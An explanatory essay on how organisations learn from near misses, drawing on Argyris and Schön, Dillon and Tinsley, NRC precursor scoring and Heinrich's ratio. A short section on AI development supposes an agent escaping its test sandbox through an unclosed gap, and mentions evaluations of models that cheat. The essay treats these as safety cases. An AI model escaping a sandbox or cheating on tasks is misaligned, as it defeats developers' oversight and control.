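# How organisations learn from near misses: insight, action and lasting change

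## What it means for an organisation to learn

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, at least partly by luck. For example, two aircraft cross paths with a few hundred feet to spare, or a nurse draws up the wrong drug and happens to read the label before injecting it. Organisational learning is, roughly, a lasting change in how an organisation works that comes from its members' experience. Researchers in management, psychology and sociology have argued about the idea since the 1970s. It matters most in dangerous industries, where organisations need to change before an accident happens.

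Most organisations learn a great deal by plain repetition. The classic case is aircraft manufacture. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, a review of the field, describe how the labour cost of airframes fell as factories built more of them, approximately according to

C_n = C_1 × n^(−a)

where C_1 is the direct labour cost of the first airframe, C_n that of the nth, and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, for instance, each doubling of the total built takes about a fifth off the cost. A factory gets this result because it has many tries and can afford its errors. The operator of a nuclear reactor has no such curve to slide down where meltdowns are concerned.

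Organisation theorists of the early 1980s took it for granted that organisations learn by trial and error. According to the first chapter of *Organizing for Reliability*, some of them then became interested in groups in which "the first error was the last trial", and which still ran risky operations under time pressure with very few errors. These became known as high-reliability organisations, and the usual examples come from nuclear power, aviation and defence. Near misses are valuable to them because they expose a weakness early and with little loss, before it causes an accident, according to *Categorizing errors in high-reliability organizations* (2025), which draws on several decades of this research.

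Near misses still give an organisation little evidence to learn from. Levitt and March point out that rare, high-consequence events provide very few observations, and that arguments over blame and liability make those few harder to interpret. One remedy is to write "hypothetical histories", accounts of what might have happened, which add both material and guesswork. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied the methods organisations use to interpret such limited experience and concluded that none of them guarantees valid knowledge, or even agreement.

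A nurse who avoids an error by reading a label in time may learn from the near miss while her ward goes on exactly as before. Whether the hospital has also learned depends on what it means for an organisation to learn.

### How a group acts, and how it learns

The best-known account of organisational learning comes from Chris Argyris, who taught organisational behaviour at Yale and Harvard, and his collaborator Donald Schön. They published it in 1978 and revised it in 1996. In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* (1996), they start with action because they regard a new, observable action as the most decisive test of whether an organisation has learned. So they first ask when a crowd becomes able to act.

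Their example is a mob of students protesting about financial aid. The students can run and shout together, but the mob cannot decide anything or send anyone to negotiate. It can do so once the students settle on a way of making decisions in the group's name, authorise particular people to act for it, and draw some boundary between members and everyone else. The group can then come to terms with the dean. Nobody has to write these rules down, or even be aware of following them. Individuals still take every action, but only some of their actions count as the group's. Eating, sleeping and gossiping with friends do not.

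On this account, an organisation likewise learns when its members learn *for* it. Argyris and Schön imagine an agency that makes television programmes for schools. A few staff members wonder what teachers do with the programmes, and look into it. If their managers care only that schools keep paying the yearly fee, the findings remain only a personal interest of the staff. But the findings can change how the agency chooses its content if the managers take up the question.

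They call this *inquiry*, and they mean something broader than a formal investigation. They take the term from the philosopher John Dewey, who used it for the whole process of moving from doubt to its resolution, including trying things out. Doubt starts when people act expecting one result and get another, and the surprise interrupts what they had been doing without much thought.

Argyris and Schön treat an organisation's practices as *theories of action* to describe what inquiry changes. A theory of action has the general form "to get consequence C in situation S, do A". Each such rule depends on values that make C worth having and assumptions about the world that make A seem like a way to get it.

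In an invented chemical plant, operators move liquid between tanks by opening one of a row of valves. The procedure in the manual is to read the number on the valve's tag first, but in practice everyone goes by position, such as second from the left for tank four. The manual expresses the plant's *espoused theory*, which its people offer when they explain or justify what they do. The operators' habits express its *theory-in-use*, which an observer could infer from their behaviour. The situation (S) and intended consequence (C) are the same in both, but the action (A) differs. The operators' action relies on the valves staying where they are, an assumption that nobody at the plant has ever stated.

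An observer has to reconstruct a theory-in-use, and more than one reconstruction may fit (perhaps the operators do read the tags when a supervisor is nearby). Argyris and Schön therefore treat each version as a hypothesis to test against more observation. Asking people is not enough. They may be unable to put their know-how into words, or they may keep quiet because admitting that practice differs from the manual would embarrass someone.

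They also make the large claim that theory-in-use mostly accounts for an organisation's identity over time. Over fifty years or so, the United States Army replaces all its people and many of its weapons. If its ways of commanding, promoting and training have held steady, those are what make it the same army. For safety, the practical consequence is that a plant that rewrites its manual after a near miss has changed its espoused theory, but only watching the operators will show whether it has changed anything else.

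Argyris and Schön's definition of organisational learning puts these pieces together. It breaks down into four conditions:

1. Members notice a mismatch between the result they expected and the result they got.
2. They inquire into it on the organisation's behalf, in roles that allow their findings to count.
3. The organisation's activity changes, meaning its theory-in-use and not just its paperwork.
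4. Members embed the result, either in their colleagues' shared picture of the work or in charts, files, procedures and tools (Argyris and Schön's "maps, memories, and programs").

At the chemical plant, contractors re-pipe the row of valves one weekend. On Monday an operator reaches for the second valve from the left, feels that the pipe is hot when it should be cold, stops, and reports it. A shift manager traces the error to the habit of choosing valves by position, and the plant fits each valve with a coupling that accepts only the right hose. A year later, new operators who have never heard of the near miss connect the right tank every time, so the plant has met all four conditions.

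If the operator had only resolved to be more careful, it would have met one of the conditions, or perhaps one and a half. Argyris and Schön wrote in 1978 that unless a lesson is embedded in the organisation, "the individual will have learned but the organization will not have done so" (quoted in the infed article *Chris Argyris*).

The definition doesn't specify how deep the change must go. Argyris and Schön use "single-loop learning" for changing methods while keeping the same aims, and "double-loop learning" for changing the aims themselves. The hose coupling example is single-loop learning, the shallower kind, but it still meets the definition.

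### Two senses of "near miss"

Confusingly, Argyris and Schön also use the phrase "near misses", for episodes that are almost but not quite organisational learning. Nobody need be in any danger in these. What narrowly fails to happen is the learning. They describe four sorts:

- Members gain a new insight and nobody turns it into action.
- One person or a small group does act on an insight, but outside the organisation's recognised activity, and its theory-in-use stays as it was.
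- The organisation changes for a while, but only certain individuals ("carriers") hold the understanding behind the change, and it leaves when they do.
- Practice changes without any inquiry, as when demand for a product slackens and the staff grow sloppy. This is deterioration.

*Incomplete learning* is a clearer name for all of these episodes, since each meets some of the conditions and misses others. It also lets "near miss" keep its ordinary meaning, an event that had a real chance of ending in serious harm. The hot pipe was a near miss whatever the plant did afterwards, and if the plant did nothing, it was also the start of an episode of incomplete learning.

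Argyris and Schön admit that their category has unclear boundaries, because it can be hard to say whether an inquiry was truly the organisation's own or whether a change has entered practice. They reply that many cases clearly fit the definition, and that it is clear what information would settle the doubtful ones. This seems fair for near misses, since an investigator can compare what people did before the event with what they do now, and can watch what a newcomer does.

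### Rival definitions

Levitt and March define learning differently, holding that organisations learn by "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". Their "routines" include rules, procedures and technologies, as well as the beliefs and culture around them. Routines are useful because they survive staff turnover. Newcomers learn the routine without the history behind it, so they can act correctly without knowing why.

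George Huber's test is much looser. As Argyris and Schön summarise it, an organisation has learned if any of its components has acquired information that is available for use on the organisation's behalf. In *Organizational Learning*, Huber (1991) sorts the field's literature under four headings, none of which is action: acquiring knowledge, distributing information, interpreting it and remembering it. *Understanding Organizations as Learning Systems* explains that, for Huber, learning changes what an organisation could do, but not necessarily what it does.

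In 1985, Marlene Fiol and Marjorie Lyles defined organisational learning as "the process of improving actions through better knowledge and understanding", a definition that Argyris and Schön quote. It is stricter in a different respect, because it requires both better knowledge and improved action.

The chemical plant example shows how much these definitions differ. Below are three other ways the story of the valves could have gone, and whether the plant seems to count as having learned under each definition.

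| What happens at the plant | Huber | Levitt and March | Fiol and Lyles | Argyris and Schön |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator describes the hot pipe in a searchable log, and nobody reads the entry | Yes | No | No | No |
| A manager wrongly blames tiredness and permanently changes the shift rota | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Crews drift, without discussing it, into opening valves in pairs; mix-ups fall and newcomers copy the habit | Probably | Yes | Doubtful | No |

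The people who drew up the rota inquired, acted and stored the result, but they were wrong. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning, in which the feeling of having learned is compelling but the supposed link between action and outcome is mistaken. Argyris and Schön deliberately include such cases in their definition, because the people involved usually cannot tell at the time whether a lesson will hold up. Under this definition an organisation can learn something false, or learn to do something evil more efficiently, so whether each lesson is right has to be judged separately.

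The definitions differ for another reason on whether the drift into pairs counts as learning. Levitt and March allow for learning by trial and error in which success simply makes a routine more likely to recur, and they note that theorists have largely not specified the underlying process. Argyris and Schön, however, require someone to have had a doubt and pursued it.

For near misses, their definition has the advantage of being based on what people do, which is what prevents the next accident. Huber's also has merit, because the log entry that nobody read may be very useful in five years, when a second operator feels a second hot pipe and somebody thinks to search the log. But a plant with a full log and unchanged habits is as exposed as it was before, and Huber's definition won't help anyone notice this because it counts the plant as having already learned.

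### The objection that only individuals learn

Some critics argue that organisations cannot learn because they do not have brains. Argyris and Schön report that Geoffrey Vickers held this view and thought that "organisational learning", if it means anything, means learning by individuals who work in an organisation. On this view, saying that an organisation itself learns is what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, which means talking about one kind of thing as if it were another. Friedman, Lipshitz and Popper (2005) make a related criticism of the research literature in *The Mystification of Organizational Learning*. They give five reasons why the concept remains so elusive, including the growing number of definitions and the habit of treating organisations as if they were people.

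Herbert Simon (1989) put the objection bluntly in *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning*: "All learning takes place inside individual human heads". An organisation can learn only if its members learn or if it takes in new members who bring knowledge with them.

An organisation can know less than its members do, or more. Argyris and Schön give the example of a social service agency that goes on sorting its clients into "single parents" or "dysfunctional families" although its social workers know very well that these labels miss much of what matters about the clients. Organisations also make mistakes "too big to admit", usually expensive ones, in which they continue a course that every member recognises as foolish.

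Something similar happens with near misses in hospitals. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* (2022) found that most nurses did not report near misses, although the rules required it, and tended to fix the immediate problem themselves. The reporting system held 22 near-miss records for all of 2020. A count that low shows that very little of what the nurses knew had reached a place where the hospital could use it, though it cannot show how much they knew.

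Conversely, an organisation can perform better than its members' abilities would suggest. Argyris and Schön mention the army and the telephone company, where structures and procedures can, at least for a time, produce brilliant performance from members who are not especially brilliant.

The individualist view also fails if one person or group is supposed to learn for everyone else. Heads of large organisations often complain that they cannot pass on what they have learned to subordinates, and an organisation may change little when one head replaces another. A group of middle-level staff may solve a problem without the solution spreading beyond the group. This leaves the position Daniel Kim states in *The Link between Individual and Organizational Learning* (1993), that an organisation can learn independently of any specific individual but not independently of all individuals.

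Simon accepted much of this. He described an experiment with two groups of five people. One group learns to solve a task by passing all messages through a central member, the other by passing them around a circle. The experimenter then lets everyone talk to anyone and swaps members between the groups one at a time. Simon predicted that each group would keep its own pattern even after its last original member had gone. He believed that somebody had already run this experiment but could not find the reference, so it is best to treat the result as a prediction. If the prediction holds, the pattern belongs to the group in the ordinary sense that it outlasts the members who first learned it.

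The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, because Argyris and Schön never claimed that anything besides people does the thinking. Their reply shows that we can't find out what an organisation has learned by adding up what its members know. Simon's warning remains valid and useful, though. He thought it usually important to say where in an organisation knowledge is held, because knowledge in the wrong place is not available when someone has to make the decision it bears on. A claim such as "the plant knew about the valves" is hard to trust until we know which person, file or piece of equipment held that knowledge.

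In *Chic, Mystique, and Misconception* (2000), Raanan Lipshitz examined how later writers refer to Argyris and Schön and judged the pair's influence superficial, because writers cite them to support their own arguments but seldom follow or criticise the theory. He attributes this to Argyris and Schön's focus on aspects of organisational learning that are important and attractive but very hard to achieve, which leads readers to overlook the more feasible lessons in their work.

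According to *Chris Argyris*, Argyris or his associates also carried out the vast bulk of the research on the pair's models of defensive and open reasoning, so little of the evidence is independent. The four conditions do not depend on those models, but they are only a way of sorting cases. Their fame is not evidence that organisations which meet them have fewer accidents. That evidence can come only from the record of actual near misses.

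### Terms from AI development

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train and test advanced AI models, are among the newest organisations to face these questions. *Training* is an automated process that adjusts a model's huge set of numerical settings until its output is closer to what the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, one common form of training, the model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever earned a high score. Developers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, so they find out what a model will do largely by testing it, and each such test is called an *evaluation*. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether a model can find security flaws in software, and others measure conduct, such as whether it cheats when a task is too hard.

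An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, often with nobody approving each step. Its mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's bad answer, such as deleting files or sending data to strangers. Developers therefore run many agents inside *sandboxes*, isolated test environments with little or no access to the internet or the company's real systems. As long as the isolation holds, developers can learn by trial and error again, much as the airframe factory did, because an agent can fail thousands of times without harming anything. If an agent gets out through a connection that somebody forgot to close, and could have done serious damage but by chance does none, the developer has had a near miss in the ordinary sense.

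## What counts as a near miss and how much it tells

Whether an event counts as a near miss depends on why it caused no harm. The Construction Index's *Power and powerlessness* describes railway workers who noticed a train about three seconds before it reached them. One shouted, and three colleagues between the rails got clear with about a second to spare. The driver had sounded the horn and put on the emergency brake, but the train ran on for about three-quarters of a mile past the site.

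The usual research definition of a near miss depends on luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events "in which chance played a role in averting failure". The track workers' escape also took quick reactions, but it was probably chance that somebody noticed the train with three seconds left rather than one. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, limit the term to "chance-dependent good outcomes". They exclude last-minute heroic rescues and bad luck such as narrowly missing a flight. They also require disaster to have been a real prospect, not just conceivable.

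Other definitions leave luck out. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* treats near misses as unintentional, potentially preventable departures from goals or standards with neutral outcomes. A technician who forgets a step would qualify if the omission had no effect on the outcome. In a thesis on patient safety, Woodier (2023) describes near misses as incidents that almost happened "but for an interruption in the sequence of events", which covers both a person who happens to notice the problem and a machine built to stop it. Woodier et al. found that safety-critical industries rarely use the term "near miss", and that there is no agreement on whether a "precursor" is the same thing.

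Luck is worth keeping in the definition because it identifies the events that an organisation cannot count on surviving again. Suppose a nurse picks up the wrong drug and a barcode scanner at the bedside rejects it. The scanner would catch nearly every such error, so the patient was never in much danger, though the hospital may want to know why the two drugs sat side by side on the shelf. If the same error is caught only because someone happens to glance at the label, it is a near miss.

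One way to tell a near miss from a safeguard working as designed is to imagine the same shift repeated a hundred times with small details changed, such as the lighting or who is on duty. The safeguard worked as designed if the patient stays safe in practically all of those shifts, but the event was a near miss if the patient comes to harm in, say, thirty. There is no sharp line between the two, and an error caught by a scanner that busy nurses often bypass falls somewhere in the middle.

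### From hazard to harm

A near miss is also different from the danger that makes it possible. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, put the difference on a scale of four stages, which they base on older work in safety science:

1. A *hazard* is a set of conditions or capabilities in a system that enables it to cause harm. An AI model that can write working cyberweapons is one.
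2. A *situation* is a hazard in a setting where it could do that harm, as when a developer releases the model to the public.
3. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm and did not, generally because of circumstances beyond the system's control.
4. A *harm event* is one that did cause harm, such as an attack with one of those weapons.

Hazards and situations are ongoing conditions, while near misses and harm events happen at a particular time. People can therefore notice a near miss by what almost happened, but they will find a hazard that has not yet led to anything only if they look for it.

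Wei and Heim's example of a near miss is a political deepfake that an AI system makes for a user and that social media platforms remove before it spreads. If the platforms remove such material reliably, Dillon and Tinsley would presumably call this a safeguard that worked. From the AI developer's side it looks more like luck, because the developer does not control the platforms, so whether a near miss counts as luck or as a working safeguard can depend on whose safeguard it was.

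The word "incident" has no settled meaning either. Wei and Heim use it for both near misses and harm events, and report that the literature on AI has no agreed definition. A narrower sense, an event in which harm occurred or a safeguard failed, is more useful for studying learning. Under this definition, an event can be both an incident and a near miss.

### Four hard cases

A pilot who breaks off a landing and climbs away is usually following procedure. The approach was unsteady, or the aircraft ahead was slow to leave the runway. Going round again uses some fuel and takes ten minutes, but the safeguard has worked. The case is different if the pilot breaks off at fifty feet because a gap in the fog happened to reveal a truck on the runway. Tinsley and colleagues might exclude this as a last-minute rescue, which seems too strict for an airline's purposes. Although the pilot acted skilfully,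 the next crew may not get a gap in the fog.

Suppose nobody catches the error and the patient takes the wrong drug but happens to tolerate it. Nothing interrupted the sequence, so on Woodier's wording this is not a near miss. On Dillon and Tinsley's, it is one if the drug could easily have done serious harm. It is also an incident, because the hospital's checks failed. Harmless outcomes are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. If the wrong drug was a vitamin pill, there was no near miss, although the same mistake with another drug might have killed someone.

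A weakness found in a deliberate test is harder to classify. Wei and Heim class the findings of red-teaming (attacking an AI model to test it) as hazards, which is right if nobody is using the model yet. But Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, was already in operation when operators tested its two emergency feedwater pumps in December 1977. These pumps supply water to carry heat away from the reactor if the main supply fails. A part was binding in one pump and fuses had blown in the other, and the operators could not control either. For as long as both pumps had been in that state, the plant had been safe only because they had not been needed.

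The last case is an AI agent that leaves its test environment through a gap and touches nothing. Wei and Heim's definitions apply both before and after a model's release, so an escape during a test can count as a near miss, depending on what the agent could have reached. If the gap led only to another sealed network, one safeguard failed and the next one held, so there was an incident but hardly a near miss. If engineers left the gap open on purpose and put dummy files behind it, they have found a hazard. If the gap led to live customer data, and the agent left the data alone only because its task that day did not involve it, the developer has had a near miss.

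Perhaps the agent would never have touched the data, whatever its task. In that case its training was acting as a safeguard. The hospital could only imagine the hundred shifts, but the developer can run the equivalent by copying the environment, restarting the agent from the same point with different tasks, and counting how often it does damage. This works only if the agent behaves in the copy as it did in the original.

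### How nuclear regulators score a precursor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) scores events numerically instead of using a yes-or-no classification. In 1978 a review group recommended that the NRC analyse potentially significant events as they appeared. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor core was damaged, an inquiry recommended the same for the whole industry. These recommendations led to a programme for scoring *precursors*, which are events or conditions that bring a plant measurably closer to core damage. Precursors therefore include some of Wei and Heim's situations as well as near misses.

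According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor has recently been reviewing about 100 to 200 event reports a year and screening out roughly 85% of them. For each remaining event, NRC analysts adjust a computer model of the plant to match what happened.

If something actually upset the plant, such as a sudden shutdown or a loss of outside power, they calculate the *conditional core damage probability*. This is the chance of core damage given that the upset has occurred. Take an invented case in which a plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The other one starts, and nothing more goes wrong. If that generator had a 1 in 50 chance of failing too, and the crew would then have had a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time, the score is

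1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500, or 2 × 10⁻³

The generator started on the day, but the analysts still count the chance that it would have failed, so they don't mistake a lucky outcome for evidence that the plant is safe.

If equipment was out of order but nothing upset the plant, the analysts calculate the *increase* in the probability of core damage over the time that the fault lasted. For a single kind of upset, this is roughly

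increase = r × t × (p₁ − p₀)

where r is how many such upsets the plant expects in a year, t is the duration of the fault in years, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances that an upset leads to core damage with the equipment broken and with it working. A pump that is broken for three months, in a plant that expects one relevant upset every ten years, scores 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ if its absence adds one percentage point to the danger of each upset.

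An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), though the threshold is higher for some upsets so that routine shutdowns do not count. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets the threshold at 10⁻⁴ for an "important" precursor and 10⁻³ for a "significant" one. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress, and four of them are shown below.

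| Event | Score | Roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browns Ferry, 1975: an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle starts a fire, and one reactor loses all its emergency core cooling | 4 × 10⁻¹ | 2 in 5 |
| Davis-Besse, 1977: both emergency feedwater pumps fail a test | 3 × 10⁻² | 1 in 33 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002: corroded reactor head, with other faults | 6 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 170 |
| Prairie Island, 1979: a tube breaks in a steam generator | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 500 |

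Three Mile Island is not on the NRC's list, because there the core damage really happened.

The 2002 event at Davis-Besse is the most recent on the list. In February of that year the operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, shut the reactor down to refuel it and to inspect the head of the pressure vessel, the thick steel lid that helps keep the cooling water in. The inspection revealed a cavity about the size and shape of a football, according to an NRC account. Boric acid had leaked through the control rod nozzles and eaten away some six inches of steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining, which the NRC gives as about three-eighths of an inch thick. The lining held the pressure, although an NRC inspection team pointed out that the vessel was never designed to rely on it for that.

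FirstEnergy found the cavity during a planned inspection, but was lucky that the lining lasted until then. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the inspection team concluded there had been evidence of corrosion since at least 1998 and the company had missed several opportunities to identify it. Staff had not properly removed boric acid deposits from the head.

On Wei and Heim's scale this might be only a situation, since no pipe burst and no alarm went off. It fits Dillon and Tinsley's definition well, because a part not designed for the job was holding back the reactor's cooling water. The score avoids this disagreement over names and allows events to be compared. The two failed pumps that operators found at the same plant in 1977 score five times higher than the famous hole.

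A full score can come too late to guide the immediate response, so the NRC makes a quicker estimate within days for that purpose. Its final analysis of the corroded head is dated March 2005, three years after the discovery. A score also covers only the routes to an accident that are in the model. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to its plant models in 2017 and added high winds in 2020, so the same broken pump might well score higher today than it would have in 2010. Most of the models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, which analysts have to judge by other means.

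### What one near miss implies about the next run

A precursor score measures how close one event came to disaster. An organisation also needs to know how often such events are likely to occur, and a single near miss can be strong evidence about that.

Suppose a company runs the same risky process again and again. Its engineers think it 90% likely that a dangerous fault occurs in 1 run in 1,000, and 10% likely that it occurs in 1 run in 20. Whichever is true, luck stops half of all faults from causing an accident. Then the company has a near miss. The chance of a near miss on any one run is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 if faults are rare and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 if they are common. By Bayes' rule, the probability that faults are common is now

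(0.1 × 0.025) / (0.1 × 0.025 + 0.9 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.85

One event raises the engineers' estimate from 10% to about 85%. The estimated chance of an accident on the next run rises from 0.3% to about 2.1%.

But suppose the company's records have only two entries, "accident" and "no accident". The near miss goes down as "no accident", which has a probability of 0.975 if faults are common and 0.9995 if they are rare. Anyone who relies on the records will calculate

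(0.1 × 0.975) / (0.1 × 0.975 + 0.9 × 0.9995) ≈ 0.098

and become very slightly *less* worried, at about 9.8%. Nothing about the event itself has changed. The records have lumped it in with all the runs in which nothing went wrong. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that people's own judgement often does much the same.

An actual accident would also have raised the engineers' estimate to 85%. Faults are fifty times more frequent under the bad hypothesis than under the good one, and luck stops half of them from causing accidents in either case, so near misses and accidents are both fifty times more frequent too. In this example, the near miss therefore gives exactly as much information about the fault rate as an accident would. If the engineers take it into account, they will need about 158 further accident-free runs before their estimate falls back to 10%.

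The near miss is weak evidence that the process can withstand a fault, and much stronger evidence that faults are common. A safeguard that always works is only twice as likely to have stopped this fault as one that works half the time. The near miss therefore at most doubles the odds in favour of the perfect safeguard, whereas it multiplies the odds that faults are common by fifty.

The 85% depends on the two hypotheses being far apart. If the worse possibility were a fault in 1 run in 200, the same near miss would raise its probability from 10% to only about 36%. Engineers also seldom have such exact numbers to start from. But the error in the "no accident" entry doesn't depend on the numbers, because as long as more faults mean more accidents, that entry can never make anyone more worried.

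### Heinrich's ratio and shared causes

In the example, the near miss and the accident result from the same fault, and luck makes the difference between them. Safety managers have often made the much broader assumption that minor mishaps in general are a warning of major ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who published his accident ratio in 1931. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* explains that he studied around 1,500 organisations and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Those 300 accidents damaged property and might have hurt someone, but many may not have been near misses in the sense of coming close to serious harm.

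Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original data are not available. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) reviews later studies of the ratio. Several found a proportional ratio, but a study in healthcare found no fixed one. Yorio and Moore then used data from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether lesser events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next.

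Before adjusting for other factors, Yorio and Moore found that each permanently disabling injury at a mine multiplied the odds of a fatal accident in the following year by 6.6, and each reportable event without injury multiplied them by 1.08. But large mines have more events of every kind, including deaths. When they allowed for hours worked and for the other kinds of event, the multiplier fell to 1.37 for a disabling injury and 1.02 for an event without injury, and the effect of less serious injuries disappeared. A multiplier of 1.02 is small but not negligible, since ten more such events in a year would be associated with odds about 22% higher.

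American mines have to report only certain events without injury, including roof falls, explosions, failures of hoisting equipment and fires that burn for more than half an hour, any of which could kill. So the study gives some support to counting events that might have been fatal, but very little to counting minor injuries.

It does not show that the minor and major events had the same causes, either. A mine with bad rock or careless managers could have more of both for separate reasons. The claim that they share causes is called the *common-cause hypothesis*. It is the claim that matters for prevention, because it implies that a company can prevent deaths by fixing the causes of its small mishaps. Yorio and Moore found that some studies traced minor and severe events to different causes and others to the same ones. Fred Manuele, a critic they discuss, argues that fatal accidents often happen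 without any warning from lesser events.

Some of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from Dutch railways. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, compared accidents with near misses in which a train had passed a signal at danger, and found the same patterns of causes in both. One would expect this, because a driver who runs a red signal and stops short of another train has done the same thing, up to the last few hundred yards, as one who hits it. A clerk who trips on the platform has done something different, and a railway could stop people tripping altogether without preventing a single collision. The hypothesis is much more plausible for near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's sense than for the broad base of Heinrich's triangle.

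Even a count of true near misses can be misleading about which fault is most dangerous. Suppose that two faults each occur a hundred times, and that luck prevents an accident 99 times with the first and 50 times with the second. The first fault then produces 99 near misses and one accident, and the second produces 50 of each. An organisation that set its priorities by the number of near misses would start with the first fault, although the second caused 50 times as many accidents.

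## Why a near miss often fails to surprise

An organisation can rank its near misses only if somebody has noticed them, and many go by unnoticed. Argyris and Schön's account of learning suggests why:

1. Inquiry starts with a mismatch between expectation and result.
2. A near miss ends as everyone hoped. The patient goes home, or the aircraft lands.
3. Many organisations check only how things ended.
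4. In those organisations a near miss produces no mismatch, so nobody inquires.

To escape this, an organisation has to check how the result came about, which it can do only if someone has stated beforehand how the work should go and how much margin should remain at the end. Suppose an airliner lands on time with eighteen minutes' fuel in its tanks. An airline that expects only that its aircraft arrive will consider this a good flight. But if the airline expects them to land with at least thirty minutes' fuel, it has reason to be surprised and to ask why the crew used part of the reserve.

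Hospital wards often have no clear rule for small errors. Most nurses interviewed for *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* either had not noticed their near misses or saw them as part of the daily routine. One complaint was that there are no clear criteria for telling a big mistake from a small one. A nurse with twelve years' experience had come to think the things she used to overlook were "not big things", and so not worth reporting.

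Surgeons have an advantage in noticing near misses because they know roughly how a patient should recover. According to *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery*, near misses after chest operations often appear as recoverable departures from the course the team anticipated. A patient whose breathing worsens for a few hours and then improves will stand out to a team that expected steady improvement.

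Judging organisations only by outcomes can rank them in the wrong order of reliability. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* warns that on a pass/fail record, a space programme with several near misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one with a single freak failure. Suppose a programme has ten near misses, each with a 1 in 10 chance of destroying the spacecraft. On average it would lose one spacecraft, but it has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of losing none and finishing with a perfect record.

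### Judging managers by results

Dillon and Tinsley tested whether people allow for luck when they assess someone's work. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss got about the same ratings as the successful one, and the manager who failed got significantly different ones.

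By Dillon and Tinsley's definition, only chance separates a near miss from a failure. Anyone rating the quality of the decisions should therefore have rated the near miss the same as the failure, or at least between the failure and the success. Rating it like the success is an example of *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. A company that promotes people on such ratings will promote some of them for being lucky. Dillon and Tinsley add that both the manager and the organisation miss a chance to learn, since nobody asks the manager to account for what nearly happened.

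In further experiments by Dillon and Tinsley, participants made the risky decisions themselves. Students ran the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover, playing for payoffs, and could press buttons to see information such as estimates of wheel damage. In one experiment, participants read data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People who had the near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

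Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that near-miss information made the situation feel less dangerous to participants without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They distinguish *perceived risk*, how dangerous a situation feels, from *statistical risk*, the probability that someone would calculate. A participant might still put the chance of a breakdown at, say, 1 in 10, but find that less worrying than before. Dillon and Tinsley also considered whether participants were simply reasoning well, since the survival of earlier missions could mean that the danger was smaller than the failure data implied, but their analysis points away from this explanation.

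If that is right, an organisation cannot correct the effect just by circulating accurate probabilities, because its staff may already accept them. In *Close encounters*, a later summary for people who work on natural disasters, Dillon draws much the same conclusion about public warnings. People with different near-miss histories will react differently to the same facts about a storm.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling of danger comes from associations in memory, whereas people estimate probabilities by following rules. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, giving too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often such cases end badly. If people have neglected the base rate, reminding them of it ought to help, but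 it would do little for people who know it and no longer feel alarmed by it.

### Two readings of the same escape

Some near misses do frighten people. Dillon gives the example of a house that survives a mudslide because trees happen to stand in the way. The owner may conclude that mudslides don't threaten the house, or that the next one will destroy it if it comes down a few yards to the left.

Tinsley and colleagues studied how people's interpretation of a near miss affects what they do next. Participants who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took fewer precautions. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to protect themselves. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a household before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and operating a deep-water oil rig with a storm approaching.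 It also held for groups with very different levels of expertise.

In her summary, Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. The labels are slightly misleading because they describe how people interpret the event, not the event itself; the owner's confidence doesn't make the house by the trees any stronger.

In a later experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about an earlier hurricane near miss with no bad consequences, some about one with conspicuous bad consequences, and others about no near miss. Those who heard about the harmless near miss were the least likely to take protective measures, less likely even than those who heard about none. General appetite for risk was similar across the groups, but the participants who heard about the harmless near miss were more optimistic, which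 explained at least part of the effect.

A safety bulletin reporting that a crane dropped its load and nobody was hurt may leave readers less careful than no bulletin would. If it adds that the load landed where six people had been eating lunch ten minutes earlier, readers will probably take the incident much more seriously.

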